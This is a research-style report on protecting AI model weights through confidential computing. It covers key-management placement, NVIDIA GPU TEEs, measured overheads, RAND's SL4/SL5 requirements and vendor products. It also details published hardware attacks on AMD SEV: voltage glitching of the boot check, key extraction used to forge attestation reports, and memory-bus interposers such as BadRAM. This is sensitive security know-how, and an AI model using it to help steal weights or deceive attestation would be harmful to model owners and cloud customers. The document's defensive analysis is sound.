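| Provider's cloud | Provider staff who control the KMS; anyone who controls the owner's cloud account |
| Owner's machine | Owner's staff who run the KMS or can edit its rules |
| Inside the TEE | No administrator, as long as the TEE and its software are sound |

All three options depend on attestation. In the first two, a forged report could cause the KMS to release the key. In the third, the owner must confirm that the KMS is running in a genuine TEE before entrusting any weights to it, and a forged report could mislead the owner.

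Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, wherever the KMS is. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. This gives an insider less time to misuse it, and requests at unexpected times fail.

### Weights in storage

A provider may also store weights that it never runs, such as an encrypted backup whose key the owner keeps in its own building. No machine at the provider receives the key, so access to it doesn't depend on an attestation report, and an attacker gains nothing by forging one. The provider's administrators and technicians can copy the file but can't read it, whatever hardware they control. The secrecy of the backup depends on the cipher and on how well the owner's staff protect the key.

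A stolen copy of the encrypted weights is still a long-term risk, because the thief can keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that advances in code-breaking, computing power and quantum computers could make the cipher breakable. Changing the key later doesn't protect the stolen copy, which still opens with the old one.

The owner should also avoid relying on a single key. Each cipher has a limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and model weights are large enough for this to matter in practice. The stored and running copies should also have separate keys, because a server that receives a shared key to load the model could decrypt the stored copy as well.

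Serving can't offer the same protection, because the server needs the key to do its work.

Neither arrangement protects the copy of the weights that existed before encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to address this. The owner can train the model on well-guarded servers and destroy the unencrypted weights after encrypting them, or train it inside a TEE and encrypt the weights before they leave, so that even the owner's staff never have an unencrypted copy.

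### Extending the protection to GPUs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two ways to bring an accelerator into the protected area.

With native support, the accelerator has its own TEE. It decrypts the weights, keeps them in memory that outsiders can't access, and turns off the debugging features that could reveal them. The key can go straight to the accelerator, in which case the main processor only passes on encrypted data and needs no TEE. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again and sends them to the accelerator. This requires two TEEs, and the unencrypted weights briefly exist in both.

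Bridging is used when the accelerator has no such features or the owner doesn't use them. The system attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE and stops other software from reaching it. Data travels unencrypted between the accelerator and the TEE. The two companies say that bridging "is not airtight" and may be open to some attacks, including certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

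NVIDIA's GPUs have had native support for confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, continuing in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. The design uses two TEEs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), software in the virtual machine encrypts data bound for the GPU and puts them in shared memory. The GPU then copies and decrypts them into a region of its own memory that the host can't read, and results return the same way.

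Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they are. Yin and Wang write that the GPU blocks access to that memory but does not encrypt it. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also describe the memory as unencrypted. Unencrypted memory fits the speed tests better, since a B300 in Yin and Wang's tests multiplied large matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed with protection on.

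The GPU needs its own attestation because an AMD or Intel report covers only the main processor and the software on it. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software. The owner can send the weights' decryption key only after NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the main processor's measurements. The owner therefore relies on two companies' signing keys staying inside their chips. Two valid reports don't prove on their own that the GPU and the processor are in the same server.

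A large model runs on several GPUs, which exchange partial results over fast links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of such links out of their paper. Hopper sends this traffic unencrypted, and the provider gives a whole group of GPUs to one customer so that no other customer shares the links. Verma and Drean note that a Hopper customer therefore has to trust the switches connecting the GPUs. Blackwell encrypts the traffic, so its switches can no longer read it, but they also can no longer add partial results together in transit, which is a useful function.

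On a Blackwell B300 server, the provider can divide eight GPUs among several customers, but it still programs the switches between them, using software called the Fabric Manager. When Yin and Wang ran two protected customers side by side, each saw only its own two GPUs. But a customer can't verify which version of the Fabric Manager set up its share, or where the switches may send its traffic. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, but a remote administrator still runs part of the system that attestation doesn't cover. Yin and Wang suggest moving the Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that customers can verify.

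Eight GPUs may also be too few to hold a large model. Yin and Wang saw 267 gibibytes of memory on each B300, or about 2.3 terabytes on all eight. A model with two trillion weights at two bytes each takes up four terabytes, so the owner would have to store each weight in fewer bytes or spread the model over more GPUs. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protected area to a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

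### What the protection costs

Four groups published measurements on NVIDIA's GPUs in 2026: NVIDIA, Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Phala (Yin and Wang) and Tinfoil (Verma and Drean). All four build or sell confidential computing, and each compared the same work with protection on and off.

| Measured by | Work and hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Serving a 397-billion-weight model on B300s, adapted software | 1–7.5% |
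| Asad and Grunseid | Serving a 229-billion-weight model on four or eight B200s, adapted software | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Yin and Wang | Serving smaller models on one B300, default settings | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | Serving Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, unadapted software | 30–57% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | Further training of finished models on eight H200s or B300s | 18–32% |

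The serving results vary so much mainly because of the software. With protection on, the GPU still calculates at nearly full speed, but each message between it and the main processor takes longer. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on a B200, sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Producing one token can take hundreds of commands. They also tested a simple imitation of a language model that used about 181 commands per step. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the commands one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded the sequence in advance and started it with a single command.

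The other main cause is that protection makes serving software wait while each token is copied back to the main processor. Without protection, the software usually prepares the next token during the copy. Yin and Wang found that, with protection on, the feature for doing both at once in vLLM, a widely used serving program, added more time than it saved. Switching it off recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed in one test. SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, two other serving programs, avoid most of the delay by using a separate worker for the copying.

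NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance and says that customers need no code changes, but customers may not get both at once. The small losses in the table come from adapted software, and performance fell by 7.5 per cent in one of NVIDIA's own test settings. Verma and Drean measured the largest slowdowns when a server handled only one or a few requests at a time. A busy service spreads the fixed delays over more work.

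Training has a higher overhead, which matters to an owner who wants to keep its own staff from ever having the unencrypted weights. The two sets of results come from different models and training methods, and the researchers explain the overhead differently. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean measured almost the same extra delay per exchange on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt those links, and concluded that the delay comes from the setup for each exchange rather than from encryption. If they are right, NVIDIA may be able to reduce the overhead by changing its firmware.

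Measurements on NVIDIA's GPUs can't be carried over to the Amazon and Google chips on which Anthropic also runs Claude.

### What RAND asks of the hardware at SL4 and SL5

RAND's report strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, for models that need SL4 or SL5, according to Irregular. Irregular is the new name of Pattern Labs, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, is a co-author of RAND's report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's three requirements for the TEE:

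- It includes protection against physical attacks.
- It generates the key that encrypts the weights and keeps that key inside.
- It runs only code that the owner has specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that the code doesn't leak the weights.

The audits and reproducible builds in the 2025 design address the third requirement. The second requirement rules out two of the three places for the KMS, including the convenient one in the provider's cloud, because only a KMS inside the TEE keeps the key inside the TEE from the start. The first requirement depends on the chip makers, and AMD explicitly states that SEV-SNP does not protect against tampering with a running server's memory bus. A developer could therefore follow the whole design on AMD's hardware and still fall short of RAND's description of SL4. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts to search for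 unknown flaws in all the components that protect the weights.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns RAND's top security level into a list of controls. Its first revision, dated March 2026 and updated in June, contains 43 controls in the format of NIST SP 800-53, a US government security catalogue. The standard's target date is 2028 or 2029. The first revision concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. The SL5 Task Force wrote the standard and has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

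The SL5 work is still a proposal. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included a talk on it in a July workshop on data centre security, alongside a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. Being presented there does not make either an official requirement.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built data centres for serving models at SL5, with strictly separated systems, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and mathematically verified communication protocols. RAND says operators could build them today with proven technology. But limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Ordinary commercial services would still have to run in data centres where many more people can reach the machines.

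### What companies have announced and what they run

NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, as reported in Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). On a bare-metal server, the customer runs its own software on the whole machine, without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA says that AI developers operate and verify the system themselves and don't have to trust the infrastructure provider. The provider's remote administrators lose the privileged access to the customer's software that a hypervisor usually gives them, but its technicians still work in the building where the server is kept.

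The launch extended NVIDIA's support for confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and some Rubin systems. Jiemian News reported that Cohere, a developer of language models, planned to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service, and that Google Cloud was extending its support to one type of Blackwell machine. Jiemian also listed CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing. Anthropic rents capacity from Nscale, but Nscale's support for the technology doesn't show that Anthropic has turned it on.

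NVIDIA also offers a reference architecture for model vendors whose customers want to run the model in their own building. The weights are delivered encrypted, and the key is released after attestation. The customer's administrators are then the insiders whom the model owner has to keep out. In *Confidential Computing for AI*, NVIDIA promises that even administrators with full system privileges can't access the model. But elsewhere in its documentation, it excludes flaws in the application, attacks that stop the service, and the security of networks and storage outside the TEE.

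In September, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a model's owner specify where others may decrypt its weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a form of attested key release in which a key broker checks evidence from the machine's processor and, if the owner requires it, its GPU before releasing the decryption key. The owner can withdraw access later, which stops the broker from releasing the key again but can't retrieve weights that somebody has already copied.

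OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Its public demonstration is weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The release's 91 automated checks test the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Pogorelec notes that the standard can't detect an extracted signing key either, and that OPAQUE refers to the research on physical attacks without claiming to have solved the problem. The Weight Custody Manifest is a developer preview, so its release is not evidence that a frontier developer uses it.

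Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes similar work with Tinfoil, in which the owner packs the encrypted weights into a container image, a standard format for distributing software. Red Hat presented it as an exploratory project, not part of a supported product.

NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on its Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights and customers' data. This is the clearest case of a named frontier developer using the technology. Sachin Gupta of Google Cloud similarly said, in a statement carried by IT-Online, that Google was bringing its Gemini models to customers' premises with Blackwell's confidential computing. NVIDIA also says that Apple will use NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud to expand Private Cloud Compute, which handles some of Apple's AI requests. The purpose there is to keep users' data private.

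| Product or use | Status | What it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Bare Metal | Launched in October 2026; Cohere plans to use it | Models and data on rented or privately owned servers |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview from September 2026 | Weights on other organisations' machines |
| SpaceXAI with Dell | In use, according to NVIDIA | Weights and data on customers' premises |
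| Gemini on Blackwell | Announced by Google Cloud | Model and data on customers' premises |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Planned expansion on Google Cloud | Users' data |
| Tinfoil's service | In use, according to Verma and Drean | Mainly users' data |

In the SpaceXAI and Gemini arrangements, a model is sent to a customer's own building, where the developer has no staff and, without confidential computing, would have to trust the customer. A developer that rents a cloud for its main service faces a different set of insiders. Anthropic helped write a paper that sets out a design for that case, but the paper does not state that Claude runs this way.

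## The voltage glitch attack on AMD's secure processor

AMD's endorsement keys stay secret and its attestation reports stay accurate only while the secure processor runs AMD's own firmware. The processor checks that firmware every time it starts. In 2021, Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin defeated this check with a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of a chip's supply voltage meant to cause computing errors. Controlling the secure processor let them decrypt a protected virtual machine's memory and extract the keys that sign attestation reports.

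### How a voltage drop can defeat a start-up check

A processor works reliably only within certain ranges of voltage, temperature, clock stability and electromagnetic interference. SecurityWeek's *Voltage Glitching Attack on AMD Chips Poses Risk to Cloud Environments* uses the term "glitching" for deliberately pushing a chip outside one of these ranges. When the supply voltage falls too low, some circuits switch too late, and the chip may flip a bit, corrupt an instruction or skip one. The attacker tries to cause such an error without disturbing the chip so much that it crashes.

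Most errors do not help the attacker. A wrong number in an unimportant calculation changes nothing, and a wrong memory address usually crashes the program. The attacker needs an error that changes the outcome of a decision, such as whether a password is correct, and may have to try thousands of times to get one.

The secure processor starts by running a short program that AMD builds permanently into the chip. The rest of its firmware is in a separate memory chip on the motherboard, which somebody with access to the server can overwrite, so the permanent program has to check what it loads. It loads a public key and compares the key's hash with values stored inside the processor. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of firmware.

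If an error makes the permanent program accept somebody else's public key as AMD's, the program still checks signatures correctly, but with the wrong key, so it accepts firmware signed by that key's owner and rejects AMD's. Later checks don't catch the mistake because they rely on what the chip has already accepted.

An ordinary software attack exploits a programming mistake that the manufacturer can usually repair, but a glitch can make even a correct program go wrong. AMD also can't replace this particular program on chips it has already sold, as it confirmed to the researchers who had studied the same start-up process two years earlier.

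### The firmware study of 2019

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) examined remote attestation on the first generation of EPYC, AMD's server processors. That generation uses AMD's Zen 1 design, and the next two use Zen 2 and Zen 3. Earlier attacks on SEV had mostly targeted virtual machines that were already running. The 2019 attack on remote attestation needed no voltage glitch.

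Buhren and colleagues found a flaw in how the secure processor's operating system checked signatures, which allowed them to run altered firmware. An attacker could install such firmware with physical access to the server or, on some motherboards, remotely through the manufacturer's ordinary update process. The Israeli company CTS Labs had reported similar flaws in 2018, and AMD had already released repaired firmware. But the chip still accepted the old version, because AMD's signature on it remained valid. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had revoked the key that signed the flawed version.

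With altered firmware, they extracted the CEKs, the permanent endorsement keys, of three processors. They confirmed the result by producing signatures that AMD's own certificates verified, and withheld the details of the flaw. They then described three ways in which insiders could benefit:

- A cloud provider could pretend to offer SEV and run its customers' virtual machines without it. Besides gaining access to their data, it would save memory, since a hypervisor that can read memory can store identical pages from different customers only once.
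- An administrator could start moving a running virtual machine to another server and use a stolen key to pose as the destination. The server that hosts the machine could be free of flaws. The machine's owner would have to permit migration, which the team thought likely because clouds use it to balance load and cope with failures.
- An administrator could install altered firmware on the host itself and have it decrypt the virtual machine's memory through a debugging function.

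The study proposed making the endorsement key depend on the firmware version, so that a customer could insist on a version without known flaws. AMD later adopted a similar design for the VCEK, the versioned key introduced with SEV-SNP. The team expected firmware to keep having bugs and wanted a way to restore trust after somebody found one. Their design required that the original secret in the chip never be visible outside the permanent start-up program, and they warned that nobody could correct an error in that program once the processor had shipped.

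### VoltPillager and the attacks on Intel's enclaves

Other researchers had meanwhile used voltage to attack Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects part of an application, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. Processors adjust their voltage to save power, and some Intel chips let privileged software request such changes. Several groups showed that malicious software could use this feature to cause errors inside an enclave and work out secret keys from the faulty results. Intel released updates that blocked these software-based attacks and changed its attestation so that a verifier could confirm the protection was in place.

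VoltPillager, a 2021 attack by Zitai Chen and colleagues, got around these updates by controlling the voltage with inexpensive hardware attached to the motherboard instead of software, so the attacker needed physical access to the machine. It was the first physical attack on SGX enclaves, according to Buhren and Krachenfels, who based their own equipment on it.

However, Buhren and Krachenfels disturbed the secure processor before any virtual machine had started, whereas VoltPillager disturbed the protected program while it ran. An attacker who tries VoltPillager's approach on a whole virtual machine risks crashing it, and has to find an error that happens to be useful in that customer's software. For Buhren and Krachenfels, a failed attempt required only a restart, and a successful one gave them control of the component that manages every virtual machine's memory key, regardless of what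 software the customer ran.

The main limit of the 2019 results was that they relied on a firmware flaw that affected only Zen 1. As of 2021, nobody had published a comparable flaw for Zen 2 or Zen 3. The voltage glitch needed no firmware flaw and worked on all three generations.

### Three processors and two cheap parts

Buhren and Krachenfels tested one processor from each generation that supported SEV at the time. They needed the server, an ordinary computer, a microcontroller board for about $30 and a device for rewriting the firmware chip for about $12. The table shows their results after they adapted the attack to each chip.

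| Processor | Design | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 | Zen 1 | 36 | 18,309 | 0.197% |
| EPYC 7272 | Zen 2 | 6 | 3,467 | 0.173% |
| EPYC 72F3 | Zen 3 | 6 | 4,653 | 0.129% |

A success rate of one in several hundred is enough, because the equipment repeats the attempt automatically and each try takes about three seconds. The paper gives an average wait of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. At that speed, however, its attempt counts imply averages of about 27 and 41 minutes. Successes also came at irregular intervals, so the experiments could not establish how long an unlucky attacker might have to wait.

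Preparation took longer than the attack. The team had to make separate adjustments for each of the three chips, and first succeeded within six hours on all of them. They prepared the Zen 3 system in under four hours.

The researchers tested only one chip per generation, so the results don't show how much processors of the same model differ. All three tests also used the same model of motherboard. It did not officially support the Zen 3 chip, but the chip's secure processor started on it, which was all the attack required. The researchers nevertheless concluded that, to the best of their knowledge, all EPYC processors of the three designs were vulnerable. This is a reasonable inference, because the start-up check worked the same way on every chip they examined and the attack did not rely on a defect in any individual chip.

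### Altered firmware that decrypts memory

Buhren and Krachenfels first used this control to replace the firmware that runs SEV. AMD's firmware normally rejects the debugging command that decrypts a virtual machine's memory unless the owner allowed debugging at launch. They altered the latest SEV firmware that AMD offered for Zen 2 so that it accepted the command regardless of the owner's choice, and then used the command on a Zen 2 system.

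The secure processor already had the virtual machine's memory key and used it on request, because the altered firmware no longer enforced the ban on doing so. The attack did not involve breaking the AES cipher or guessing the key. The virtual machine's measurement stayed the same, so the owner would have received no warning.

Zen 2 predates SEV-SNP, which has a similar debugging command and a similar ban. The researchers expected the same approach to work on SEV-SNP, but they demonstrated the decryption only on the older technology. They did not test accelerators, so the result concerns only the main processor's memory.

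This attack requires the virtual machine to run on, or move to, a server that someone has tampered with. The researchers acknowledged that this is still a challenge in a modern data centre with access controls and round-the-clock surveillance. A technician who repairs servers is much better placed to do it than an administrator who only logs in remotely. The altered server would also take longer to start, because it restarts after every failed attempt.

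### Extracted keys that sign false reports

The second use was to read out the secrets from which a processor computes its endorsement keys. Buhren and Krachenfels derived the CEKs of all three processors, and for the Zen 3 chip they also derived the VCEKs for every possible combination of firmware versions. As proof, they signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone could check against the public keys on AMD's server.

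Altered firmware affects only the server it runs on, whereas a copied key also works against other servers. "One Glitch to Rule Them All" describes an attacker who buys an EPYC processor solely to extract its key.

Under SEV and SEV-ES, the host's secure processor checks the destination's key before a virtual machine moves, and it accepts only a key from the same generation, so an attack on a Zen 2 host requires a key from another Zen 2 chip. The provider may also require its own signature on the key of any server that joins its cloud. "One Glitch to Rule Them All" does not consider this a serious obstacle for an administrator, whose job can include obtaining such signatures for new servers.

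Under SEV-SNP, a migration agent handles a virtual machine's migration and receives the key to its exported memory. The researchers argued that a forged report could persuade an owner to accept a malicious agent, which could then decrypt the memory. They based this on AMD's specification and did not test the attack. It also requires the owner to allow migration, because otherwise there is no agent to replace. Even if the owner forbids migration, a forged report can still deceive them when the virtual machine is first launched.

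| Result | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Running unapproved code on the secure processor | Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Carried out in 2021 |
| Decrypting memory despite a ban on debugging | Zen 1 and Zen 2 | Carried out in 2019 and 2021 respectively |
| Deriving CEKs | Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Carried out in 2021 |
| Deriving VCEKs for all firmware versions | Zen 3 | Carried out in 2021 |
| Reading memory through a malicious SEV-SNP migration agent | Zen 3 or a later design with SEV-SNP | Argued as a scenario |

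The Zen 3 result matters most for current services because SEV-SNP is the version cloud companies now offer to protect against a malicious hypervisor. The study demonstrated the cryptographic part of that attack in full by producing keys that AMD's certificates confirm as genuine. It did not test whether a real SEV-SNP customer's software would accept the forged report and hand over its data.

### Why version-bound keys did not help

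AMD designed the VCEK to allow recovery from the kind of leak that the 2019 study found. The chain of hashes achieves this if the attacker gains control no earlier than the firmware stage, because the firmware receives only the value for its own version.

The glitch took effect earlier, while the permanent program was deciding which firmware to accept. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that the VCEK depends on the firmware's version number, not on what the firmware does. The number is part of the data that AMD signs, so on an intact chip AMD's signature guarantees that it is correct. Once the chip accepts firmware signed by somebody else, it loses that guarantee and can no longer distinguish between old, new and malicious firmware.

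The permanent program then passed values derived from the chip's original secret to the team's firmware, and the team could use them to calculate the VCEK for every firmware version. The condition attached to the 2019 proposal was therefore not enough to protect the keys, because the attack did not require the original secret to leave the permanent program. The team suggested calculating future keys from a hash of the firmware itself, so that malicious firmware would receive a key that was useless to its author.

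### The dispute over physical access

Buhren and Krachenfels sent AMD their findings, including their experimental setup, before publication. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement for the paper. According to Sharma's *AMD hardware security tricks can be bypassed with a shock of electricity*, an AMD spokesperson told The Register that the attack requires physical access to the server. Sharma took this to mean that the attack had no real-world implications. Carnevale's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers* also reports AMD's reply that the attack was not remote.

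Robert Buhren then contacted the technology site TechRadar to disagree. In *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, he explains that the attacker needs physical access to a suitable EPYC processor, but not necessarily the one running the victim's virtual machine. "A malicious admin could buy the CPU somewhere," he said, and then use its keys on systems in the data centre. He thought this made the attack much more dangerous, because nobody would have to tamper with the provider's machines. He added that new firmware from AMD would not stop the glitch. AMD had not answered TechRadar's request for comment when the article appeared.

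AMD's reply is accurate for the altered firmware, which has to run on the victim's host. It doesn't address extracted keys. Extracting a key also takes physical access, but the attacker can do it on a chip they own, so the data centre's locks and cameras don't prevent it.

Buhren's answer is also weaker on whether the remote part was practical. He cited proof-of-concept code, published with his team's earlier work, that used a key from one processor to read a protected virtual machine's memory on another. That work concerned the first version of SEV. For SEV-SNP, the team had extracted new keys and described an attack, but had not carried it out.

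SecurityWeek wrote that the four hours needed to prepare a system significantly lower the risk in practice. That preparation time would hinder a technician who has to work unnoticed in a guarded data center, but it matters little to an administrator who has a processor at home and needs to extract its key only once.

Buhren and Krachenfels conclude that SEV cannot adequately protect confidential data in the cloud from insiders such as rogue administrators, and that its remote attestation must be considered broken on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. The evidence supports this for an administrator who has obtained a key, from a purchased chip or from an accomplice, but a hypervisor login alone doesn't let an administrator produce a glitch.

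### Firmware TPMs and newer processors

The secure processor does other work besides SEV. On AMD's Ryzen processors for desktops and laptops, it can run a firmware version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores secrets such as the key to an encrypted disk. Buhren and Krachenfels' group listed the firmware TPM among the secure processor's uses in its slides on the glitch at the Black Hat Europe security conference in November 2021.

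In 2023 researchers at the same university reported an attack on it called faulTPM. They used a voltage glitch and about $200 of off-the-shelf parts to access everything the firmware TPM stored on Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*. If a laptop's disk encryption, such as Microsoft's BitLocker, relies on the TPM alone, a thief could use this attack to read the disk.

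AMD responded more formally than it had in 2021. AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* rates the vulnerability as high severity and lists Ryzen processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3 as affected. It describes how an attacker with specialised hardware and physical access may compromise the secure processor's start-up check and then run code of their choice. The follow-up confirms that a successful glitch exposes whatever the secure processor guards, so the damage extends beyond SEV, but it provides no new evidence about cloud servers.

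A glitch attack on Zen 4 became public in August 2025, when AMD published a bulletin about a report titled "Code Execution on Zen 4 PSP using Voltage Fault Injection". PSP is an older name for the secure processor. According to the copy of the bulletin in the vulnerability database Vulners, *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), the researchers tested a Ryzen 8600G, a desktop chip, and the glitch could make the faulTPM attack possible on it.

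AMD lists many more products as affected than were tested. According to heise online's *AMD and Intel plug numerous security holes* (2025), they include EPYC processors with Zen 4, the Instinct MI-200, MI-300 and MI-350 series of data-centre accelerators, and the Ryzen 9000 series, whose desktop chips use the Zen 5 design. AMD offered no updates, saying that such physical attacks are outside the products' threat model.

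AMD therefore accepts that a glitch can affect its Zen 4 server chips. But the desktop test only ran code on the chip, which was the first stage of the 2021 study's attack. The test did not decrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory or extract a server's endorsement key, and no published glitch attack has extracted an endorsement key from a chip newer than Zen 3. Assuming that Zen 4 server keys can be extracted in the same way means extrapolating from older chips, though AMD's list makes that a fairly safe assumption for a cautious customer.

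AMD's later bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), covers EPYC processors up to the 9005 series, which uses Zen 5. It credits Muyan Shen with reporting problems that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the secure processor. AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model, but this time released updated firmware as an additional defence. The bulletin doesn't mention voltage, so it is not evidence of a glitch on Zen 5. Since an update helps, at least part of the problem probably lies in firmware that AMD can replace, unlike the permanent start-up program that Buhren and Krachenfels attacked. Tom's Hardware also describes the Fabricked attack, in which a malicious hypervisor forged reports and enabled debugging on Zen 5 EPYC processors without a voltage glitch.

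## Physical access as the limit of the vendors' promise

In 2016 AMD promised to protect a customer's data even from a malicious data centre administrator. When researchers later reported attacks that such an administrator could carry out by opening a server, AMD replied that SEV-SNP does not cover them. Like AMD, Intel and NVIDIA offer protection against hostile software but leave the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. Since late 2024, researchers have shown that attacking the hardware costs far less than earlier work had suggested, and others have broken AMD's protection without opening a server.

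### How AMD's promise narrowed

AMD's wording from 2016 applies both to administrators who work remotely and to those with physical access to the server. In its 2020 white paper, AMD conceded that it had not designed the versions before SEV-SNP for a malicious hypervisor, so the 2016 promise was too broad even for remote administrators. AMD also excluded tampering with the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory, while the server is running.

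AMD has relied on that exclusion ever since. Its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (30 September 2025) concerns an attack that requires access to the motherboard. AMD declined to release any mitigation because the attack falls outside its published threat model. Four weeks later it gave a second team the same answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD still promises protection from a rogue administrator who works over the network, but not from an administrator or technician who puts a device inside the server.

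Intel replied to the second team in a similar way. In Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company stands by its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. But in a white paper on Total Memory Encryption, which encrypts a computer's main memory, Intel describes the feature as protection from "certain physical attacks". Both statements can be true, because encryption stops a thief who removes a memory module from reading its data on another machine, but the customer has to work out which physical attacks Intel means.

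Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, although it promises protection from administrators with full system privileges, and that none of the three companies states the exclusion prominently. Customers then repeat the promise without the exclusion. Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations whose public assurances about the technology were confusing, misleading or false. Many of them recommend the technology for servers in remote places, where physical access is one of the main dangers.

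### The case for the exclusion

The vendors' first argument is that a server in a large cloud sits in a guarded building, where the cloud provider, rather than the chip maker, controls the locks, cameras and staff. Goodin agrees that the physical protections at Amazon, Microsoft and Google are extremely robust and make an attack on the memory bus much harder. If a customer trusts the building's security, the processor only has to protect against hostile software.

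The argument is weaker for a customer who can't tell which building the server is in, and an attestation report doesn't give the location. "I don't even have a way to verify where the server is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind two of the 2025 attacks, told Goodin. The guards also work for the provider, so they may stop a stranger but not a technician with a work order, and they don't protect the customer from the provider itself. Goodin notes that outsiders don't know whether a government could compel a cloud company to attack its own customers' protected machines.

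The other argument concerns overhead. Intel's first protected enclaves, on chips for personal computers, covered at most 256 megabytes of memory according to Goodin, or 512 according to the researchers who attacked their successors. With so little memory to protect, Intel could use encryption that gave a different result at every write, together with checks that detected altered or outdated data. These protections require the processor to keep a changing number for each small block of memory and consult it whenever it uses the block. The extra storage and memory traffic grow with the amount of memory protected, which on a server may be a terabyte or more.

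Intel therefore chose a simpler cipher for servers and dropped some of the checks. Jerry Bryant, an Intel spokesman, told Goodin that fully addressing physical attacks on memory would involve "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership", and that the company was still looking for a better balance. Intel no longer sells the stronger design, even for small memories. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal to make attestation depend on more than the chip, notes that Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance.

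Critics accept that the engineering is difficult but object to what the vendors sell. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in a 2025 post, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, that physical access is exactly what such technology exists to withstand. Moore, the founder of the security company RunZero, told Goodin that it was "the entire point". Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that vendors design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, whereas many customers buy them so that they don't have to trust the operator. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for customers who fear only a break-in over the network, but it removes much of the value for customers who fear the people running the machine.

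### Memory encryption that repeats itself

The attacks on memory exploit the fact that AMD's encryption produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address. Intel's servers use a cipher with the same weakness. Cryptographic programs often handle a small set of values in an order that depends on a secret key, so an observer who recognises enough repeated ciphertexts can work out the key.

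To stop a hypervisor from watching for repeated ciphertext, Intel's TDX withholds the ciphertext from outside software, and AMD added a feature with the same purpose, Ciphertext Hiding, to its Zen 5 server chips. Neither measure changes the encryption, so the same ciphertext still travels along the memory bus, and someone who attaches a device to the bus can record it.

An interposer is a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer copies the traffic to a recording instrument, while an active one interferes with the signals so that a request for one memory location goes to another.

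### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

BadRAM, which became public in December 2024, needs no interposer. Every memory module contains a small record of its own size, which the computer reads at startup. Shen and Qin describe how BadRAM alters that record so that the module appears twice as large as it is. Two addresses then lead to the same physical memory, and an attacker can reach protected data through the second.

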